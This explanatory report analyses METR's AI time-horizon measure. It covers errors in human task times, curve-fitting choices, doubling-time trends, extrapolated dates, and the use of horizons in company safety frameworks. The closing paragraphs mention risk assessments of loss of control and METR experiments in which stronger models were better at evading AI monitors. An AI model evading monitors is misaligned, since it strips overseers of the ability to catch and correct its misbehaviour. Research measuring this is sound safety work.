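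The evidence for a correction of this exact size is weak. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon, depending on the random draw. Using that result to estimate the effect of removing noise is also an extrapolation, because nobody has observed the suite with less noise than it has now. For leading models in general, METR suggests a cut of about 30% but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. By contrast, it thinks the 80% horizon should perhaps be about 20% longer.

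METR also tried a simpler check, setting every task listed at more than eight hours to exactly eight hours and fitting the curves again. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, while those of older models changed less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that the high figures don't result from grossly exaggerated times for a few long tasks.

The check supports that narrow conclusion, since a listed time of 30 hours for a 10-hour task no longer affects the result. It can't detect a two-hour task that METR lists as six hours, or an estimated eight-hour task that really takes three. METR also points out that shortening tasks can be expected to shorten horizons even if the original times were right. With the longest task at eight hours, a horizon of more than ten hours for Opus 4.6 is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed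 shape of the curve.

### Errors that all the times share

Random errors in the human times partly average out over 228 tasks, but errors shared across tasks don't. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compared the two kinds. It included uncertainty about the human times in the horizon estimates, which METR's intervals leave out. This uncertainty came from failed attempts, tasks with few baselines, and tasks with only an estimated time.

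| Change to the human times | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include their random uncertainty | confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed attempts | 28% to 47% longer |
| Make all times too long or too short by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Widening the intervals by 14% makes little practical difference, because the interval for Opus 4.6 already runs from 5 to 66 hours. Counting failed attempts gives an increase close to the 34% in the example above, where one of four attempts failed. This increase is probably an upper estimate, because METR notes that many failures had nothing to do with the task.

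Correcting for failed attempts and correcting for noise change the time horizon in opposite directions. For Opus 4.6, multiplying the two ranges gives anything from a 23% cut to a 10% increase in the published 12 hours, or roughly 9 to 13 hours. This calculation is rough, because nobody has published a fit that makes both corrections, and counting failures would also change the amount of noise. The result suggests that the published figure is less biased than either correction alone would imply.

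The factor of 2.3 follows almost directly from how the scale works, because if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too. For Opus 4.6, a shared error of up to that size would put the horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours. An error that large would require METR's whole pool of baseliners to differ from other skilled professionals as much as one baseliner typically differs from another. Such a gap seems unlikely for the whole pool but plausible for a narrower comparison, such as between METR's contractors and engineers who already know a project well.

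ErnestScribbler also describes a possible error that can't be tested without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. This would distort the scale unevenly and could affect the growth trend, which otherwise barely moved in the reanalysis. The post is self-published, and its author says that AI wrote practically all the code, so it needs independent checking. However, its main result on failed attempts is in the same direction that METR had already given.

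### Comparing models with people's success rates

The baseliners' failed attempts can also be used to draw a success curve for people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* does this to compare models with the baseliners' own reliability, and defines a model's horizon as the task length where the model's curve crosses the human one.

The crossing point is easy to calculate. Write h and β for the model's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B for the same two values on the human curve. Setting the two success rates equal and solving for the task length t gives

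log t = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

The trouble lies in the denominator. When the two slopes are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and small changes produce enormous horizons. Suppose that people succeed half the time on 90-minute tasks, with a slope of 0.5, and that a model has a 50% horizon of three hours. The result depends on the model's slope:

| Slope of the model's curve | Task length where people catch up |
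|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.5 hours |
| 0.6 | 96 hours |
| 0.55 | about 3,070 hours |
| 0.5 | never |

A model with a slope of 0.55 is less reliable on short tasks than one with a slope of 0.8, yet it gets a far longer horizon on this measure. The crossing point is at 3,070 hours, where both the model and the people would succeed only about 2% of the time. No baseliner has worked on a task anywhere near that long, so the crossing point is not useful for judging the model's ability on real tasks.

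This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve is unusually shallow. Its horizon on this measure was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author warns against reading much into the number and concludes only that the model had roughly caught up with METR's existing baseliners, who had weak incentives to do their best.

When the author assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon was 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when models would match people moved much less, from early 2026 to late 2026, so the proposal may still be useful for studying the direction of progress. But its estimate for any one model is far more sensitive to the human data than METR's horizon, which would at most double if every human time doubled.

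Baseliners who gave up on a task also distort the human curve. Someone who quits a six-hour task after 40 minutes lowers the human success rate at six hours, even if they could have finished it with another day's work.

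## How much do the curve-fitting choices matter?

On 3 March 2026, METR lowered its 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after finding a mistake in how it had fitted the success curve. The tasks, the human times and the agents' passes and failures stayed the same.

### The penalty term

METR looks for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. The standard measure for this is the log-likelihood, written L here, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to each result. Until March, METR's code maximised

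10 × L − β²

instead of L alone. The second term is a penalty that grows as the curve gets steeper. Statisticians often add such a term, a technique called regularisation, to stop a fit to sparse data from producing extreme values. Here it made every curve slightly shallower than the results justified. METR left the term in its code for convenience but raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

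The curve crosses 50% at the horizon h whatever its slope, but the slope affects which h fits best. With or without the penalty, the fitted curve has to predict the same overall pass rate that the agent achieved. Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success on tasks shorter than h and raises it on longer ones. For a strong agent, most tasks are shorter than h, so the predicted total falls and h has to rise to make up for it. For a weak agent, most tasks are longer than h, so h has to fall.

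The table shows this for an invented suite of six tasks that take a person 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. Each agent's overall pass rate stays the same while the slope changes.

| Agent | Overall pass rate | 50% horizon, β = 1 | 50% horizon, β = 0.6 | 80% horizon, β = 1 | 80% horizon, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 26% | 4 min | 2.8 min | 1 min | 17 s |
| Middling | 50% | 32 min | 32 min | 8 min | about 3 min |
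| Strong | 74% | 4 h 16 min | about 6 h 7 min | 1 h 4 min | about 36 min |

METR's penalty changed the slopes much less than this, but the pattern was the same. It shortened the 50% horizons of weak models, lengthened those of strong ones and generally shortened 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, removing the penalty raised the slope from about 0.53 to 0.60, which cut the 50% horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

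### Failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

Even without the penalty, a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve. A failed attempt lowers L by ln(1/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate the curve predicts for the task. The drop is 0.69 if the curve predicts 50% and 6.9 if it predicts 99.9%, so one failure on a very easy task can lower L as much as ten failures on tasks at the agent's horizon.

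The logistic curve's predicted success rate approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, but METR finds that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. These failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, with a lower β. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the predicted failure rate on a one-minute task is about 0.14% with a β of 1 and 1.9% with a β of 0.6.

To test how much this matters, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6 and left its other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The new horizons imply a slope of at least 0.9.

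So a better record produced a lower headline figure. If two agents did equally well on long tasks but one failed more five-minute tasks, METR's method could give the less reliable agent the longer 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would rank them correctly. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, which it attributes to that model being closest to the limit of the task suite. Without longer tasks to constrain the right-hand side of the curve, a change on the left can shift the whole curve.

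Tasks that take people between one and 15 minutes are probably responsible. Dropping all the SWAA tasks, which take people under a minute, changes horizons by less than 10%, whereas perfect scores on every task under 15 minutes cut this horizon by a quarter.

### The other curves METR tried

METR fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve, including a logistic curve with a single slope for all models. METR saw little sense in the old penalty, which pulled every slope towards zero, but thought that pulling slopes towards their average might make sense. Predictions on unseen data kept improving as this pull got stronger, so METR used the limiting case, in which all models share one slope.

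Several other versions allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The simplest multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so no prediction can exceed 99.5%. METR took the idea from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but says it did not choose the exact number carefully. Another version also treats repeated attempts at a task as related, so failing one task several times counts for less than failing several different tasks.

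The Cauchy curve has a thicker tail than the logistic curve, so it approaches 100% more slowly. Where the logistic curve predicts 99.3% success, a Cauchy curve with the same horizon and slope predicts about 94%. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failed task like a death. Gus Hamilton had already fitted it to METR's data.

METR also refitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates. Under this rule, a failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts four times as much as one where it predicts 50%, instead of ten times as much.

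The last four methods assume no fixed formula. The simplest averages the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, called LOESS, fits a short straight line around each length, using the nearest half of the data and giving the closest tasks the most weight. The other two allow any shape as long as success never rises with task length.

METR's March note gives horizons for some of these curves after the correction for noisy human times, along with the percentage change the correction made. Dividing out that change gives approximate horizons for Opus 4.6 without it:

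| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope for each model (METR's method) | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | about 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | about 11.2 h | about 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8.4 h | about 1 h 36 min |

METR estimates that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, the alternative methods lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for most other models vary less than those for Opus 4.6.

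All these results are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, but that is only partly reassuring because most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon. Random errors would raise it about as often as they lower it. The effects of reasonable choices also add up. By the same calculation, fitting a common slope to the private tasks alone gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 5 hours 46 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

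### Which curve predicts unseen tasks best

METR compared the curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. For every model and task family, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts on that family, then predicted them. It left out whole families because tasks in a family are so similar that the model's results on one would reveal its results on another. METR scored the predictions by both squared error and likelihood.

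The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both scores. METR concludes that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did slightly worse, and about as well as one another.

This is a good argument for a common slope, and so for a figure of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12. It is not conclusive, because the test averages over many models and all task lengths, and the curve that predicts best overall may not predict best for the strongest model on the longest tasks. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no held-out test can check predictions beyond that length.

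A common slope also makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth in this case, so the 80% figure adds no information. METR's chart could no longer show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 despite its shorter 50% horizon. Separate slopes can reveal such differences, but METR's test suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope is noise.

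*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with an exponential one on a different kind of task, the mathematical programming puzzles of the Project Euler website. In the exponential curve, success falls with human time as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats the logistic curve as a convenient description of the results, not as an explanation of why models fail.

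### The dispute over Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The logistic curve can also fit poorly near the horizon itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% (±15 points) of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, yet METR's original paper gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. Between 30 minutes and two hours, the fitted curve fell below the error bars on the observed results.

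That zero comes from only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic probably avoided training the model in cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If so, the failures would reflect a gap in one subject and be only weak evidence about the effect of task length.

Six tasks are too few to settle whether the curve was wrong. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a horizon of 59 minutes predicts 25% success on three-hour tasks. An agent with that chance on each of six independent tasks would fail all six about one time in six. The tasks were also similar to one another, which makes failing all of them even more likely.

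In the replies, one reader suggested setting the horizon at the start of the first length band in which a model falls below 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be two hours, double METR's figure. But the one-to-two-hour band had only eight tasks, so one more failure there would have put the model below 50% and cut its horizon to one hour. A smooth curve avoids such jumps by using results from tasks of all lengths, although this also lets six contests affect the estimate at one hour.

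Another reader had already refitted METR's data without assuming a formula for how success rate changes with task length. For each length, the reader estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length and counted that length as a possible horizon if the data could not rule out a 50% rate. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's because METR assumes a logistic curve, which lets tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon help locate the 50% point.

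The post also reconstructed horizons from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, using a slope of 0.7 for every model and ignoring which tasks each model had passed. These horizons grew over time much as METR's did. This agrees with METR's later finding that separate slopes add little, and it means the horizon is largely the overall score converted into hours.

Converting accuracy to a time horizon magnifies small differences. One reply listed overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The nine-point gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a tripling of the horizon, from 94 minutes to 289. This is expected on a suite whose tasks span many orders of magnitude in length, because each extra step in difficulty multiplies the human time.

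### A Bayesian refit and the 80% horizon

The independent reanalysis that estimated METR's 80% horizons to be off by a factor of about ten was a Bayesian refit, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. Bayesian methods start from a stated range of plausible values and update it with the data. The refit gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time and partly on a random component. It also gives each task its own slope, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, whereas METR gives each model a slope.

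The random component was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. The table compares METR's 80% horizons with two from the refit, one for a task of typical difficulty and one averaged over all tasks of the same length. In the comments on the post, a METR researcher tentatively identified the second model as Claude Opus 4.5.

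| Model | Refit, typical task | METR | Refit, average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 21 min | about 15 min | 0.8 min |
| Newest model, probably Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 min | 42 min | about 5 min |

The refit's author at first took METR's figures to describe a typical task, but the METR researcher replied that they are closer to an average over all tasks. If so, the figures to compare are 42 minutes and 5 minutes, and the two methods give very different estimates of the same quantity.

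Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, had built his own Bayesian version and also averaged over all tasks. For the strongest recent models, his 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected that the outside refit found such short horizons because it mixed measured and estimated human times. Errors in the estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which makes the spread in difficulty seem wider. He used only tasks with measured times to calculate his horizons.

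Barry's explanation is plausible, and most of the other evidence also suggests that METR's 80% horizons are too short. Removing the penalty raised them, and so did most of the alternative curves. But his result predates the March correction, so part of the factor of two may have come from the penalty.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, both at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They started from the logistic curve with one slope for all models, because it beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which converts human time into difficulty:

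log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the AI's ability, and f is a flexible curve that never decreases. All 26 AIs share the same f. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each model, which Fithian and Nguyen think is why they brought no improvement.

A second version gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows tasks in the same family to be hard or easy together. It also allows an agent's repeated attempts at a task to resemble one another. If attempts were independent, the agents should have passed every time or failed every time on about 60% of their tasks. They did so on 83%, so repeated runs carry less information than the same number of independent runs would.

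To test the versions, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both flexible versions had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The advantage is clear mainly in the pooled results, because for most individual AIs the margin of error on the difference includes zero.

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. In that flat part, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. An AI therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases cover the same distance on METR's chart.

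Suppose an agent passes 52.5% of two-minute tasks and 47.5% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls evenly between them on a logarithmic scale of task length. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes. If both rates rise by 2.5 percentage points, to 55% and 50%, its horizon becomes 30 minutes, almost four times as long.

In Fithian and Nguyen's chart of revised horizons, the largest changes are for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the flexible curves almost coincide with the shared-slope logistic curve. The results can still differ from METR's published figures, because sharing the slope by itself lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by about 30%.

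The researchers also plotted each AI's ability α directly, stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale. The result matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own revised horizons did. They conclude that METR's method may measure general ability on these tasks more than literal human time. If so, the figures would still be sound for ranking models, but for models in the flat stretch, the number of minutes would be a less reliable guide to which tasks they can complete.

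The shape of f is unknown above 30 hours. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the same straight line, and warn that checks based on a linear model would not detect a change. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics when they added the longer tasks of TH2. If difficulty for AI barely rises between 30 and 100 hours of human time, a model could triple its horizon over that range with little improvement, but if difficulty rises steeply, a large improvement would barely change the horizon.

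## Is the growth trend steadier than the figure itself?

Every published horizon depends on the choice of tasks, human times and curve. In its March 2026 note, METR combined several of these choices for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The values marked "about" in the 80% column and the single-slope row come from dividing out the percentage changes METR reports.

| How the horizon is calculated | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
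|---|---|---|
| As published after the March fix | 11 h 59 min (interval about 5 to 66 h) | about 1 h 10 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8.4 h | about 1 h 36 min |
| Human times corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| Private tasks, noise correction and one slope | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 3 min |

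The reductions overlap, so multiplying them gives too low a figure. Using only private tasks cuts the 50% horizon by 40%, the noise correction cuts it by 36%, and the single slope cuts it by 30%. Multiplying these reductions would leave about 3.2 hours, but METR's calculation with all three changes gives 5.6 hours.

The three changes overlap because each partly removes the same distortion, which affects models near the end of the task suite. Noisy times for the longest tasks lengthen the horizon most when a model has its own slope and many of its passes are on long tasks. The noise correction cuts the horizon by only 6% with one slope for all models, and by 26% on the private tasks alone, where Opus 4.6 has a shorter horizon.

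METR's published interval accounts for the choice of tasks, but not for noise in the human times, errors that all the times share, or the choice of curve. The estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes falls just inside the lower end of the interval, but this is only weak reassurance because the estimate has sampling error of its own. METR calculated no interval for it, but the usual factor of two in each direction would give a range from about 2 hours 40 minutes to nearly 11 hours.

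### Doubling times on the two suites

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The doubling time is the number of days in which the fitted horizon doubles. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it compared the results over three periods and gave 95% intervals for some of them.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
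|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These intervals are much narrower than those for single models. The upper end is 1.4 to 1.6 times the lower end, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6's horizon. A line through many models averages out much of the error in each one.

The top row matches exactly partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their TH1 horizons in both lines. These models are at the far left of the chart and strongly influence the slope. The rows below are a fairer test. In them, the doubling time fell by about a fifth because the new tasks shortened the older models' horizons and lengthened the newer ones'.

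The starting year affects the doubling time more than the task suite does. On TH1.1, counting from 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half, from 196 days to 89. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, every 131 days means sevenfold, and every 89 days means 17-fold.

Estimates over short periods also change quickly as new models come out. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for the year to date, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's TH1 figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days, shorter than either the 2024 or 2025 figure. The methods may differ, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 also came out in between, and Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's horizon.

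In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, compared with 89 days in January. The difference does not show that progress slowed, because the November estimate comes from newer models and follows the addition of longer tasks. The January figure was also slightly too short, because it predates the March fix. Cutting the newest horizon by 20%, while leaving a starting point six doublings earlier unchanged, would lengthen the January figure to about 94 days.

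Other analysts have found that the trend changes fairly little with the method. ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would be at most 13 days on a figure of 131 days. The reanalysis kept the same tasks, though, and METR's change of tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by twice as much.

The form of the success curve also matters little for the long-run trend. One reply to *How to game the METR plot* notes that many different curves still give exponential growth. Fithian and Nguyen revise the horizons but do not dispute the growth. They point out that the method fits the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential pattern is observed rather than assumed.

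### Why a shared error leaves the doubling time alone

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor c, then on METR's logarithmic chart

log₂(c × h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h)

If the human times are all too long or too short by the same factor, the trend line on a log scale moves up or down but keeps its slope. For example, if three leading models released four months apart have horizons of one, two and four hours, the doubling time is four months. If METR's baseliners took twice as long as typical professionals, the correct horizons would be 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, and the doubling time would still be four months.

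The trend would reach any given horizon later, however. The delay is

months of error = log₂(factor) × doubling time

For Opus 4.6, the gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is a factor of 2.25, or about 1.2 doublings. At doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months, that is four to five months of growth. The table converts other errors into months the same way, using METR's November doubling time and the long-run one.

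| Error in the horizon | Factor | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, all tasks against private tasks | 1.7 | 2.7 months | 4.8 months |
| Opus 4.6, published figure against 5 h 20 min | 2.25 | 4.2 months | 7.5 months |
| All human times wrong by the typical spread between people | 2.3 | 4.3 months | 7.7 months |
| Any horizon wrong by a factor of ten | 10 | 12 months | 21 months |

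The faster horizons grow, the less a given error in measuring them shifts forecast dates. This is why a co-author of the original paper, writing in METR's note on the measure's limits, considers two things more important than any one model's horizon: the slope of the long-run trend and the date when a straight-line extrapolation reaches one working month, or 167 hours, which the paper put at 2030.

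The same extrapolation for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much that date depends on the time-horizon figure and how much on its growth rate. These dates are calculations, not forecasts.

| Doubling time | 167 hours reached, starting from 12 h | 167 hours reached, starting from 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | November 2027 |
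| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2028 |

More than halving the starting horizon delays the predicted date by three to eight months, while changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days delays it by 13 to 17 months. Both doubling times come from METR's data on the same suite, so anyone using the trend to predict a date has to choose which years of progress to extrapolate.

### Errors that grow with task length

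A shared error does not change the slope only if it is the same factor for short and long tasks. If METR's times are right for ten-minute tasks but three times too long for ten-hour tasks, newer models' time horizons are overestimated, older models' are not, and the trend line is too steep.

METR's note argues that overestimating the longest horizons would not affect the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. A threefold overestimate at the top would remove 1.6 of those doublings, making the long-run doubling time about 222 days instead of 196, a 14% difference. For the same reason, METR's co-author is not worried about whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

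Recent growth covers a much shorter range, so the same error affects its estimate more. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that the organisation may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. The move to TH1.1 increased the reliance on estimated human times. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, five have a human baseline, compared with six of 14 before.

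A comparison of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large the effect could be. On TH1.1, GPT-4o has a horizon of 5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released about 18 months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The table assumes that GPT-4o's horizon is right and that any error in the human times for longer tasks changes Opus 4.5's horizon by the same factor.

| METR's times for long tasks are | Corrected horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doublings in 18 months | Doubling time |
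|---|---|---|---|
| half the true length | 640 min | 7 | 80 days |
| correct | 320 min | 6 | 93 days |
| twice the true length | 160 min | 5 | 112 days |
| three times the true length | about 107 min | 4.4 | 127 days |

A threefold error in all the long tasks at once is unlikely, but it would lengthen this doubling time by more than a third. It would remove much of the acceleration but barely change the long-run trend.

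It is unclear whether these errors overstate or understate recent growth overall. Random noise in the longest times exaggerates it, while leaving out failed attempts understates it. Giving the hardest tasks to the strongest baseliners would also understate it, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that bias.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trend probably understates progress for another reason: it uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. This is a fair point about how to interpret the slope, but it does not make the doubling time of the 50% horizon wrong.

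Corrections that affect only the newest model can greatly change a short trend. Lee lists GPT-5 at three hours and Opus 4.6, released six months later, at 12 hours, which is two doublings, or one every three months. If Opus 4.6 is put at 5 hours 20 minutes instead, the horizon doubled only 0.83 times, or about once every seven months, which is close to the rate since 2019. This calculation leaves GPT-5 unchanged, which is reasonable because neither correction moved most earlier models' 50% horizons much. These two models alone therefore cannot show whether progress was accelerating in early 2026.

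### Growth on real work and beyond the data

The conversion into months also assumes that the gap between the task suite and ordinary work stays constant. Naam notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months each. But he argues that the gap grows every month. By his figures, the original AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

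OpenAI's internal success rates support him at the 80% success threshold, where the implied horizon barely rose between March and October, but much less at 50%, where it doubled in about five months. At 50%, the horizon for real work at one company therefore grew almost as fast as the horizon on METR's chart, from a much lower starting point.

Agreement about past growth is also weak evidence of how long that growth will last. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of growth to the TH1.1 data. The models predicted left-out results about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts differed greatly. A longer record would help only if it covered a period in which the models' predictions differ.

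METR's co-author sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do any human task would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for this with a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Little data is available to set this parameter, and according to METR's note, changing it alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

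## Which safety decisions use time horizons today?

Forecasters use the growth trend to estimate when future systems will arrive. AI companies and regulators face a more immediate decision about when a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union have each published a framework for that decision, but none of the editions below sets a threshold in hours of time horizon. They use METR's horizons only as evidence, alongside other benchmarks, staff surveys and expert judgement.

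### What the frameworks measure

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double their earlier rate, and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

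Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. The baseline has to be at least as fast as the fastest progress sustained over three or more model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double progress.

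In July, Anthropic narrowed the acceleration test. If AI tools only kept progress from slowing, they would be making a large difference, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the point at which progress starts to become self-reinforcing. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI progress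 that is substantially faster than in the past, and another for a model that could, at a comparable cost, do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter define their own risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. A company could define a tier by a time horizon in hours, but the code doesn't require this.

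| Framework | Edition | Terms of the threshold for AI-driven AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | cost of replacing research staff, or pace of capability gains |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | help given to each researcher, or calendar time per model generation |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | pace of AI progress, or replacement of a research team |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | tiers that each developer defines |

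Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic reworded its threshold in both April and July 2026. The 2025 editions show the kind of terms companies use but may not match the latest wording.

The three companies' thresholds all concern AI's effect on research. A time horizon covers only self-contained tasks, so anyone using one to estimate that effect has to assume what share of the research consists of such tasks.

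Anthropic's original policy used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as its benchmark for autonomy, according to a note dated October 2024 on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the autonomy threshold would have required the next level of safeguards, ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that this much autonomy called for ASL-3. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because it thought they could miss new risks or be too cautious. These changes came five months before METR published its first time horizons. METR later estimated a horizon within the 2-8 hour range for Claude Opus 4.5 and above it for Claude Opus 4.6.

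### Horizons in METR's risk assessments

METR assessed the risks of GPT-5 in August 2025 and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the GPT-5 assessment a big step forward in judging to what extent new or near-future models could cause a catastrophic loss of control, but it does not link that risk to a specific time horizon.

Such an assessment treats the horizon as a rough upper limit on the length of project an agent could complete, and uses the growth trend to estimate roughly how soon a later model could reach a dangerous level.

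A horizon of one working week, 40 hours, serves here only as an illustration of such a level. It is 3.9 doublings above Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, or about 14 months at the 109-day doubling time that METR measured on TH1 for models released since 2024. From 350 minutes, the upper end of Codex-Max's range, it is 2.8 doublings, or about 10 months. Even if the true horizon had been twice the estimate, METR's conclusion about Codex-Max would have been the same, but there would have been less time left to prepare. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra, measured on a different task suite, came 12 months after the Codex-Max assessment.

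Horizons also matter when choosing a monitor, a second AI system that checks an agent's work for hidden misbehaviour. In METR's experiments, models with longer horizons were better monitors but also better at evading monitors. METR hopes to work out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches.

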